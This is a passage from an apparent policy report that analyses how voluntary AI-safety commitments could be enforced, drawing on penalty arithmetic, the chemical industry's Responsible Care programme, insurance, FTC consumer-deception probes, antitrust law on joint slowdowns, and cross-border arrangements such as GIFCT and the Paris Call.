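
| Share of cheats caught each year | Highest annual cost at which compliance pays: permanent expulsion | Highest annual cost at which compliance pays: one-year suspension |
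|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The American chemical programme of the 1990s was close to the top row. A company that cared only about money would have followed the rules that cost it nothing and ignored the rest.

Harsher penalties can make up for poor detection, but only up to a point. With 10% detection, the regime would have to add a fine of about 73 to the expulsion to deter as much cheating as 50% detection does. That fine exceeds seven years of membership benefits, and a voluntary association would struggle to collect it.

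Checkers' mistakes also weaken the incentive. If they catch 10% of cheats but wrongly expel 5% of honest members each year, the limit falls from 4.7 to 2.4, because honest companies can no longer count on their reward. This is a danger in AI, where test results are often open to dispute. Impatience lowers the limit too. A developer that expects the race to end soon might give next year a weight of only 0.7, which would reduce the limit with 50% detection from 8.2 to 5.4.

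All these limits are proportional to the value of membership. If membership is worth 1 a year instead of 10, each limit is a tenth as high. Existing AI arrangements probably give their members little beyond goodwill and some useful information, so the threat of losing membership couldn't enforce a rule that delays a valuable model for months.

### Exposure

Publicity is the easiest penalty to use, because critics don't need the company's consent or a place in the regime. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published a statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it courts investors, employees and the public with "safety branding" while weakening its safety pledges.

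The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), safety researchers signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the criticism came from more than one faction.

Some of the charges are easy to support. In February, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that it also told prospective investors that each version of its model Claude can help build the next, which could give it a competitive advantage. But the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to defend, since it published the new policy and an executive explained it to TIME. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills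 in California and New York.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National requested comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The delay is weak evidence that the statement had any effect, because it was not a direct reply to the critics and Amodei had been calling for slower development since September.

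The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That doesn't prove investors would ignore every safety scandal. Most of them had probably decided to buy before the statement appeared, and the statement relied largely on facts that were already public. Still, exposure evidently does little harm to a company when the people who object don't provide its money.

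Exposure can also fall hardest on the companies that promise the most. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Critics couldn't have accused a developer of dropping a promise to pause if it had never made one. If critics judged every developer by the same list of rules, companies would have less reason to avoid making promises.

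### Expulsion and lost contracts

American chemical distributors, which store and deliver other companies' chemicals, built a stricter programme than the manufacturers did. The manufacturers' programme, Responsible Care, required them to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and the distributors' association responded to the manufacturers' questions by launching its own programme in 1991. But each manufacturer audited in its own way, and the distributors got tired of the differing demands. In 1998 their association voted to require every member to have a common on-site audit by an outside firm.

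Nash reports that the association suspended several companies that missed a 1992 self-assessment deadline, and all of them later met the requirements and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and later nine more for refusing site inspections. An expelled distributor risked losing business with manufacturers that wanted proof of safe handling. Nash calls the loss of a business relationship a "direct and effective sanction", but she had no data on whether the distributors' environmental record improved.

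The association expelled these companies for refusing to be inspected, which is much easier to prove than mishandling chemicals. An AI regime could likewise suspend a developer automatically for turning away an evaluator or missing a report, and use a slower procedure for disputes about whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would be a poor penalty at present. An expelled developer would lose access to other members' warnings about security flaws, which could make its models more dangerous for everyone. A better penalty would be to take away its vote or its right to advertise its membership, while still sending it the warnings.

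Losing contracts would hurt more, but customers can also withhold contracts to oppose a safety rule. The National notes that Anthropic is in a legal battle with the White House, which demanded that it remove some restrictions on how the Defense Department uses its models. A regime that relies on large customers therefore needs some way to protect members that lose business by following the rules. For example, the other members could agree, as far as competition law allows, not to offer the same customer a model without the disputed safeguard.

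### Insurance terms

An insurer can reward safety every year, without waiting for an accident or a broken promise. Trout lists the main tools: charging careful companies less, making each company pay part of any loss, monitoring its conduct, and refusing cover or claims if it ignores agreed precautions. These tools have to outweigh moral hazard, the carelessness that being insured encourages.

Insurance could help most where a company can't pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a developer has assets of 100 and a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only 1, because it can't lose more than its assets. A safety measure that costs 3 and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by 5, but it would save the developer only 0.5, so the developer won't pay for it.

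If the developer had to insure against the full harm, a fair premium would be about 10. The safety measure would cut the premium to 5, so the developer would spend 3 on the measure to save 5. But it wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because it would pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1. This is one reason Trout thinks catastrophic cover would need a legal mandate.

The incentive also disappears if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, because the premium then stays at 10. Trout cites critics of insurance as a form of regulation, who have found insurers that charged too little to win customers and others that encouraged box-ticking or hiding information. Trout would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because that company would in effect set its own premium.

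Even without a mandate, insurers can put conditions on ordinary cover, such as data-breach insurance. This may improve a developer's everyday security, but it would do little about a catastrophe that the policy excludes.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable when a company uses it to sell a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choice. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019, it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

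On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the inquiry had been under way for months. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

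Two weeks later the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what it did. Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

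On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). At the beginning of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation or what action could follow (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced any findings by early December.

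This route could give the White House accord some legal force. If a signatory with no outside auditor told customers that one checked its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

The FTC can only hold a company to its own statements. A promise to run tests "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, and a company can usually withdraw a promise openly before acting against it, as Anthropic did in February. Politics may also affect enforcement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

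Legal risk can also make companies more reluctant to promise anything precise. When the Canadian chemical association asked its members in 1983 to sign a one-page statement, several balked because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use it as the standard of proper care. AI companies' lawyers presumably give similar advice.

A joint agreement could reduce this problem by requiring every member to publish an annual statement, signed by its chief executive, of whether it followed each rule. No member could then gain an advantage over the others by staying vague. Chemical executives signed such statements under Responsible Care, but the statements went to their association. If AI companies published theirs, regulators, customers and investors could compare them with what evaluators and employees had found.

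### What norms and learning can do without penalties

Some scholars think that critics of voluntary programmes exaggerate the need for penalties. King and Lenox set out the reasons for this view before testing it. Executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers. Managers who follow a code for years may come to see its duties as a normal part of the job. Companies that meet regularly can teach one another safer, cheaper methods. The chemical association took this seriously enough to hold thousands of meetings a year.

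The best evidence for this view comes from interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical firms in 1995, which Nash summarises. Some firms said Responsible Care had changed little or they used it mainly for publicity, while others had rethought how they worked. But all 16 had begun to audit the carriers of their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that didn't meet the new criteria. Almost all had also become more involved with their local communities.

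Interviews are weaker evidence than emissions data, because managers may describe their company too kindly. But King and Lenox didn't measure these activities, so both findings can be true. Norms seem to have been enough for the cheaper changes, such as talking to neighbours, which is fairly cheap, and stricter deliveries, where much of the cost falls on the distributor. They don't seem to have been enough to make plants cut their own emissions, which can require expensive new equipment.

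Supporters of informal pressure can also cite the nuclear institute's closed rankings, but King and Lenox note that a powerful regulator backed the institute.

AI developers can probably learn from one another without penalties when the lesson also protects the company that applies it, such as a way to stop attackers from stealing a model. Norms among their employees also have some force, as the July letter showed. A rule that makes a company wait while its rivals go ahead is much more like the expensive emission cuts. The chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect companies to follow such a rule for long without a penalty.

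Penalties can hinder learning because companies that expect punishment report fewer near misses. A regime could avoid this by waiving penalties for failures that a member reports promptly and fixes, and suspending only members that hide them. It could withdraw that protection when the same failure happens again, so that companies can't use prompt reporting to excuse carelessness.

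## Staying within competition law

Some of the penalties most likely to make a company follow the rules, such as cutting it off from customers or suppliers, could be illegal if competitors agree to impose them. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they produce. A joint safety rule can have similar effects, since customers wait longer for better models if developers agree to slow down and have one fewer company to choose from if developers agree to shut out a careless rival.

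Companies can also profit from a delay that makes nobody safer. Suppose two developers each earn 100 a year from their current models, and training a better one costs 30. A developer that upgrades alone takes 50 from its rival and ends up with 120. If both upgrade, neither wins customers from the other, so each ends up with 70 and customers get better models. If they agree to wait, each keeps 100 and customers go without the better models. The agreement is worth 30 to each developer, even if neither does any safety work during the delay.

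### The dressmakers' private court

In the 1930s, American makers of expensive dresses complained that makers of cheaper dresses were copying their designs. Neither patent nor copyright law protected the designs, so the manufacturers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off.

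The Guild's 176 members sold more than 60% of women's garments in the higher price range, so hardly any fashionable shop could do without them. Its staff visited shops to look for copies and audited members' books. It fined members who broke the rules, and its own tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy. This was a much more complete self-governance regime than AI companies have built.

The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop, and in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The Guild wanted to argue that its methods were a reasonable response to the harm from copying. The Court replied that even if copying were illegal, manufacturers could not combine to suppress it with a boycott. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments.

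The Guild also restricted discounts and advertising, which made it look like an ordinary cartel. An AI regime without such rules would be easier to defend, and courts have since become more willing to consider justifications. But the boycott made the Guild both effective and illegal, and AI companies would face the same difficulty.

### How American courts judge safety rules

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as banning only unreasonable ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts have two ways of deciding which are unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, and courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight expects this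 classification to determine whether a court upholds an agreement to slow AI development. If the court saw the agreement only as a limit on output, a safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

Even the rule of reason leaves limited room for safety arguments. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused in 1978 to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and left that question to Congress. Under that ruling, AI companies can argue that a rule gives customers better or more trustworthy models, but they will have more trouble arguing that less competition would protect people who never use a model. Protecting those people is a large part of the reason for having the rule.

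Technical standards usually do better in court because they help buyers compare products, but judges look closely at who wrote the standard and how. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that an influential fire-safety code might soon allow plastic pipe. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this from antitrust law as political lobbying. It accepted, though, that private standards can benefit buyers when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure prevents bias.

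Two statutory protections are relevant to AI companies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, but companies that notify the government of a joint research project in time risk paying only the actual losses. A 2004 amendment extends similar protection to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part. Neither protection would cover an agreement to delay products.

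### Where European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million under this article for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had also been holding legitimate technical meetings about exhaust-cleaning equipment. AI companies could commit the same offence if they wrote a minimum safety standard and then agreed not to exceed it.

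European law also makes it easier than American law to count public benefits in an agreement's favor. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers with over 90% of the European market to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

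The Commission says in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a standard normally raises no problem if any competitor can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and access is on fair terms. The guidelines also describe sustainability standards that the authorities expect to leave alone, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. To qualify, a standard must leave companies free to exceed it. It must also not significantly raise prices or lower quality, unless the participants have no more than 20% of the market.

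The Commission hasn't made clear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. Under the guidelines, benefits to the wider public count when the customers largely belong to the group that benefits. A catastrophe would hurt users of AI along with everyone else, so developers have a better argument under EU law than under US law. But they would have to show that their agreement reduces the danger. They would have to judge this themselves, and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they got it wrong.

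### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

**Sharing threat information** is the safest kind of cooperation. Attackers often try the same trick on several developers, so one company's warning helps the others without affecting what any of them sells. In 2014 the American agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that their statement covered technical details, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, and doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on their models' abilities or release dates. The Frontier Model Forum's members also exchange warnings about worrying abilities, which could reveal what a rival is about to launch. Neutral staff could reduce that risk by removing names and dates before passing on a warning.

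**Common tests** help customers compare models and save developers from duplicating work. The objection is that the largest companies might design a test that suits their own models or costs more than a small competitor can afford. They can answer much of this objection by publishing the method, letting any developer take the test and leaving each company to decide how to respond to its own results.

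**A common minimum standard** goes further because companies agree on what they will sell. It tackles free riding directly, but it can remove cheaper products from the market, or keep out newcomers if it requires more than safety justifies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules. A standard is easier to defend if outsiders help write it, the companies publish their evidence, and members may exceed it.

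**Refusing to deal with companies that don't comply** would give the standard some force against free riders. But the members would be judging a competitor whose customers they hope to win, much as the dressmakers did. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court limited automatic condemnation of such exclusions mainly to groups that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. Advanced chips and computing power could easily count as things a rival needs.

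A company takes much less legal risk when it decides alone whom to deal with and on what terms. A bank may generally choose to buy only from developers with outside auditors, and a regime can help by publishing a list of those developers. Banks would take more risk if they agreed with each other to boycott developers without outside auditors. Developers would also take a risk if they agreed with each other not to offer the Defense Department a model without a safeguard that Anthropic had refused to remove.

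**A joint delay of training or release** is the riskiest kind of agreement. Its supporters argue that no company can sustain a long delay alone, and that customers don't benefit from a model that causes a catastrophe. But a joint delay resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts condemn most readily, and it may save the companies money. Holland & Knight note that a court would take a very different view of a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable. Such a promise wouldn't help companies that also had a private understanding about the timetable.

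A delay would be easier to defend if it lasted a few weeks, began only when an outside evaluator found a specified danger, and required each company to use the computing power it saved for safety work. The last condition would remove the profit in the example of the two developers. Even then, companies would be unwise to try it in the United States without government protection.

### The dispute over a waiver

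When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". According to Holland & Knight, the limits he had in mind could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

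Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Both men can be right because they were talking about different things. Companies can share warnings and develop tests under existing law. The limits on speed that Amodei wanted are close to the joint delay at the other end of the scale. Fear of the law can still hold back harmless work, as Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* before the dispute began.

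The request grew, or at least seemed bigger to critics. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He feared that the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing.

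Other officials were less hostile to cooperation but no more supportive of an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern and suggested the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

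On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. They argue that the four companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development on September 12, and that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. According to a fuller version of Huamani's Los Angeles Times report, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they do object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

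The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to include facts that suggest competitors agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Four executives can support the same proposal without having made a deal, and Amodei's essay treated coordination as still needing the government's help. The plaintiffs would also have to show that development slowed and that they lost something as a result. Records of the private safety talks could strengthen their case if the talks covered release dates.

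The case was still at an early stage in November. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. A judge refused the separation, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December on whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

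The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting officials trade competition against safety at all, arguing that they would soon trade it against other social goals too. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

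The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers don't measure opinion among competition lawyers in general. But they do suggest that the dispute is narrower than it sounds, since even experts who thought existing law was adequate saw a use for clearer advice on how it applies.

### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

| Remedy | What companies gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance guidance | A general account of what the agencies will leave alone, available to newcomers too | It doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a new administration can withdraw it |
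| Review letter | The Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Companies must disclose the plan, and customers can still sue |
| Statutory exemption | Protection from private suits as well, if Congress writes it that way | It may protect too much or outlast the reason for it |
| Government direction | A public body approves and supervises the agreement | Officials need technical knowledge and may put politics before safety |

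The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies issued the last set in 2000 and withdrew it in 2024. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, another free-market group, wants more certainty about standards and safety testing. Precise safe harbours would probably be enough for the first two of the five agreements and for an open minimum standard. They would help less with a joint delay, because a subscriber could still sue for triple damages.

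A review letter suits a detailed plan, such as common terms for outside evaluators. In 2014 the Justice Department reviewed a proposed system for exchanging information about cyberattacks and said it did not intend to challenge the system. AI companies could ask for a similar letter without waiting for the new guidelines. The department might refuse to approve some parts of the plan, but the companies would learn which parts to change.

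Government encouragement isn't enough to give companies immunity from competition law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme. Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore probably wouldn't protect the six companies if they discussed limits on speed at their regular meetings.

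The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Officials used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the act exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, and it is doubtful whether it could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

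Congress could write a new exemption for that purpose, but it would have to guard against the kind of collusion the Justice Department alleged in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of having conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduces pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a way to develop the equipment faster. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrict one another's work on pollution in future.

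A safer exemption would cover only limits that an agency had approved, and never prices, customers or wages. It would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. An official would attend every meeting, and the companies would publish the minutes after removing anything dangerous. Outside evaluators would report whether the companies had used the extra time for safety work, since an agreement that merely saved them money would be hard to tell from a cartel.

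A law that limited each company's speed directly would avoid most of these problems, because competitors wouldn't have to agree on anything. In November, Amodei proposed such legislation, with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would still be tempted to shape the law in their own favour, as Ferguson and Gomez fear, but they would have to do so in front of legislators and smaller competitors.

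## Extending the rules across borders

If Congress limited the speed of AI development, American developers would have to obey, but a developer in China could still train a model and put it online for anyone to download. Private rules can sometimes reach companies that a law can't, as long as those companies have something to gain by accepting them.

### Five routes abroad

| Route | How the rule travels | Does it exist for AI models? |
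|---|---|---|
| Supply contracts | A company makes the rule a condition of doing business | Yes, but the leading American developers don't sell in China |
| Market access | Companies abroad follow the rule to keep customers, as at least one Chinese DNA supplier did | In part: buyers could insist on outside audits, but they can download open-weight models without a contract |
| Technical compatibility | Companies adopt a shared format so that their products work together | Yes, for connecting agents and labelling AI-generated content |
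| Subsidiaries | A multinational applies its head office's rule wherever it operates | Yes, but head offices already make most decisions about models |
| Mutual recognition | One country's scheme accepts certificates from another's | Only for management systems |

Developers can use contracts to set rules for customers in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate. OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before. But a developer can't impose safety conditions on customers it refuses to serve, so these bans also prevent both companies from using contracts to extend their safety rules into China.

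Market access gives less leverage over AI developers than it did over DNA suppliers. A Chinese gene supplier lost revenue when it lost Western customers. But a Chinese AI developer may earn nothing when a bank in Frankfurt downloads its open-weight model, so it loses little if the bank rejects the model.

Companies on both sides of the political divide adopt shared formats more easily. Huawei belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. In 2024 TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, began using a labelling format for AI-generated content that Adobe, Microsoft and others had developed.

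Subsidiaries matter mostly as a possible loophole. If a rule covers only models trained in the United States, a developer could avoid it by moving a training run to a data centre abroad. The rule should therefore cover every model the corporate group trains, in any country.

Mutual recognition has begun with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. Certification bodies in many countries, including China, can accept one another's certificates for such standards. But the certificates cover how a company organises its work, not whether its models are safe. In the chemical industry, outside certification of management systems did little to reduce emissions.

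### How technology companies shared a blacklist

The closest precedent among technology companies is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in June 2017, the same month the British and French leaders threatened to make internet companies legally liable for extremist material. The four had already agreed to build a shared database of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of images and videos.

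When a member finds a terrorist video, it computes the video's fingerprint and adds it to a shared database. The other members check new uploads against the database. Similar videos have similar fingerprints, so a small edit doesn't necessarily defeat the system. The video itself never leaves the company that found it, and each member decides what to do about a match. Companies with different rules, in different countries, can therefore use the same database.

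On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video, blocking 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. Users kept editing the video to get past the filters, and the forum's members shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions.

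The forum had been little more than a joint project of its founding companies. After the attack, New Zealand and France led a campaign for stronger commitments, and the companies turned the forum into an independent organisation. It got its own staff, a procedure for responding to attacks in progress and, in 2020, a director who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center.

The reform probably helped members react faster, but it couldn't control what happened elsewhere. When a gunman streamed his attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Amazon's video service Twitch cut the stream within two minutes. A copy on Streamable, a smaller site, still drew more than three million views before it came down.

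### Whose definition of terrorism?

The founders needed a definition that companies could apply in many countries, so they relied on the United Nations list of sanctioned groups and people. That list covers Al-Qaeda and Islamic State but not Hamas, which the United States and the European Union call a terrorist organisation. It also largely omits white supremacists who act alone, such as the Christchurch gunman. The forum first made exceptions for particular attacks and in 2021 widened its categories to include attackers' manifestos.

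Human Rights Watch and other groups warned in 2020 that outsiders couldn't check what was in the database and that governments were gaining influence over it. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that assessed the forum in 2021, worried that the focus on Islamist groups could lead to discrimination against Muslims. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels", because a few large companies' judgements spread to the rest. A wrong entry can spread the same way, for example when a filter mistakes evidence of a war crime for propaganda.

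The forum grew from four companies to roughly 30 by the middle of the decade. Members must forbid terrorism in their terms of service, publish transparency reports and commit to human rights. TikTok, one of the world's largest video services, was still not a member in 2024, when *WIRED* reported that its application had failed. Its absence made the forum less effective against terrorist videos.

Nobody has shown convincingly how much the forum reduces the spread of terrorist material. Its reports describe the contents of the database but not how many posts members removed because of it. Members also run their own filters, which makes the database's effect hard to isolate. The best evidence in the forum's favour is that competitors have kept using it for years.

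AI developers could apply the forum's method to known tricks for getting round safeguards. They would find it harder to agree on which answers are dangerous. Chinese rules require generative AI to respect "core socialist values", which no Western developer would accept as a safety standard. Developers would be much more likely to agree on a definition that covered help with biological weapons but left out political speech.

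### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have made safety commitments, but mostly in separate texts from the Western ones.

| Arrangement | American companies | Chinese companies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, from May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax | Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |
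| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | None | Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere, Domyn (Italy), Mistral AI, Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (Britain) |

Among these texts, only the Seoul commitments have both American and Chinese developers as signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the first sixteen companies to sign, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates followed through by publishing safety frameworks, but none of the twelve frameworks that METR listed came from a Chinese company.

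The Chinese commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that Chinese ministries helped to set up. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect data, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. But the commitments set no common threshold at which a company must stop. Chinese companies also have to satisfy their government's rules, whatever they promise their competitors.

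Some Chinese developers and researchers have gone further. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels and red lines for severe risks. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, was among the initial individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and to build on companies' voluntary commitments. By signing, Tang accepted the idea of common limits, but his signature doesn't bind Z.ai.

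Agreement among governments has also weakened. The United States and China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that China was among 58 signatories at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

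### What the Paris Call adds

The official lists of signatories to the Paris Call don't match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The lists probably differ partly because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The text also varies, with "verification" among the urgent aims in the French and Dutch copies but not in the Canadian one.

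Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing from every list of signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion without signing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Several signatories make specialised products, such as Synthesia's video avatars, and are not competing to build the most capable general model.

Still, one promise could help rules spread. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A buyer in Norway could then compare an American model with a French one without trusting either developer's summary. Regulators could also accept a test from another country instead of repeating it, which would be a step towards mutual recognition. But the signatories haven't named anyone to run the repository or set a date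 for it.

They also rely on an international network of government testing bodies to make test results comparable. China was not a founding member of that network, so Chinese developers have no obvious way to take part.

Developers promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment is broader than many safety rules, which apply only once a product goes on sale. But it excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The exception matters because Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face runs the best-known library of them.

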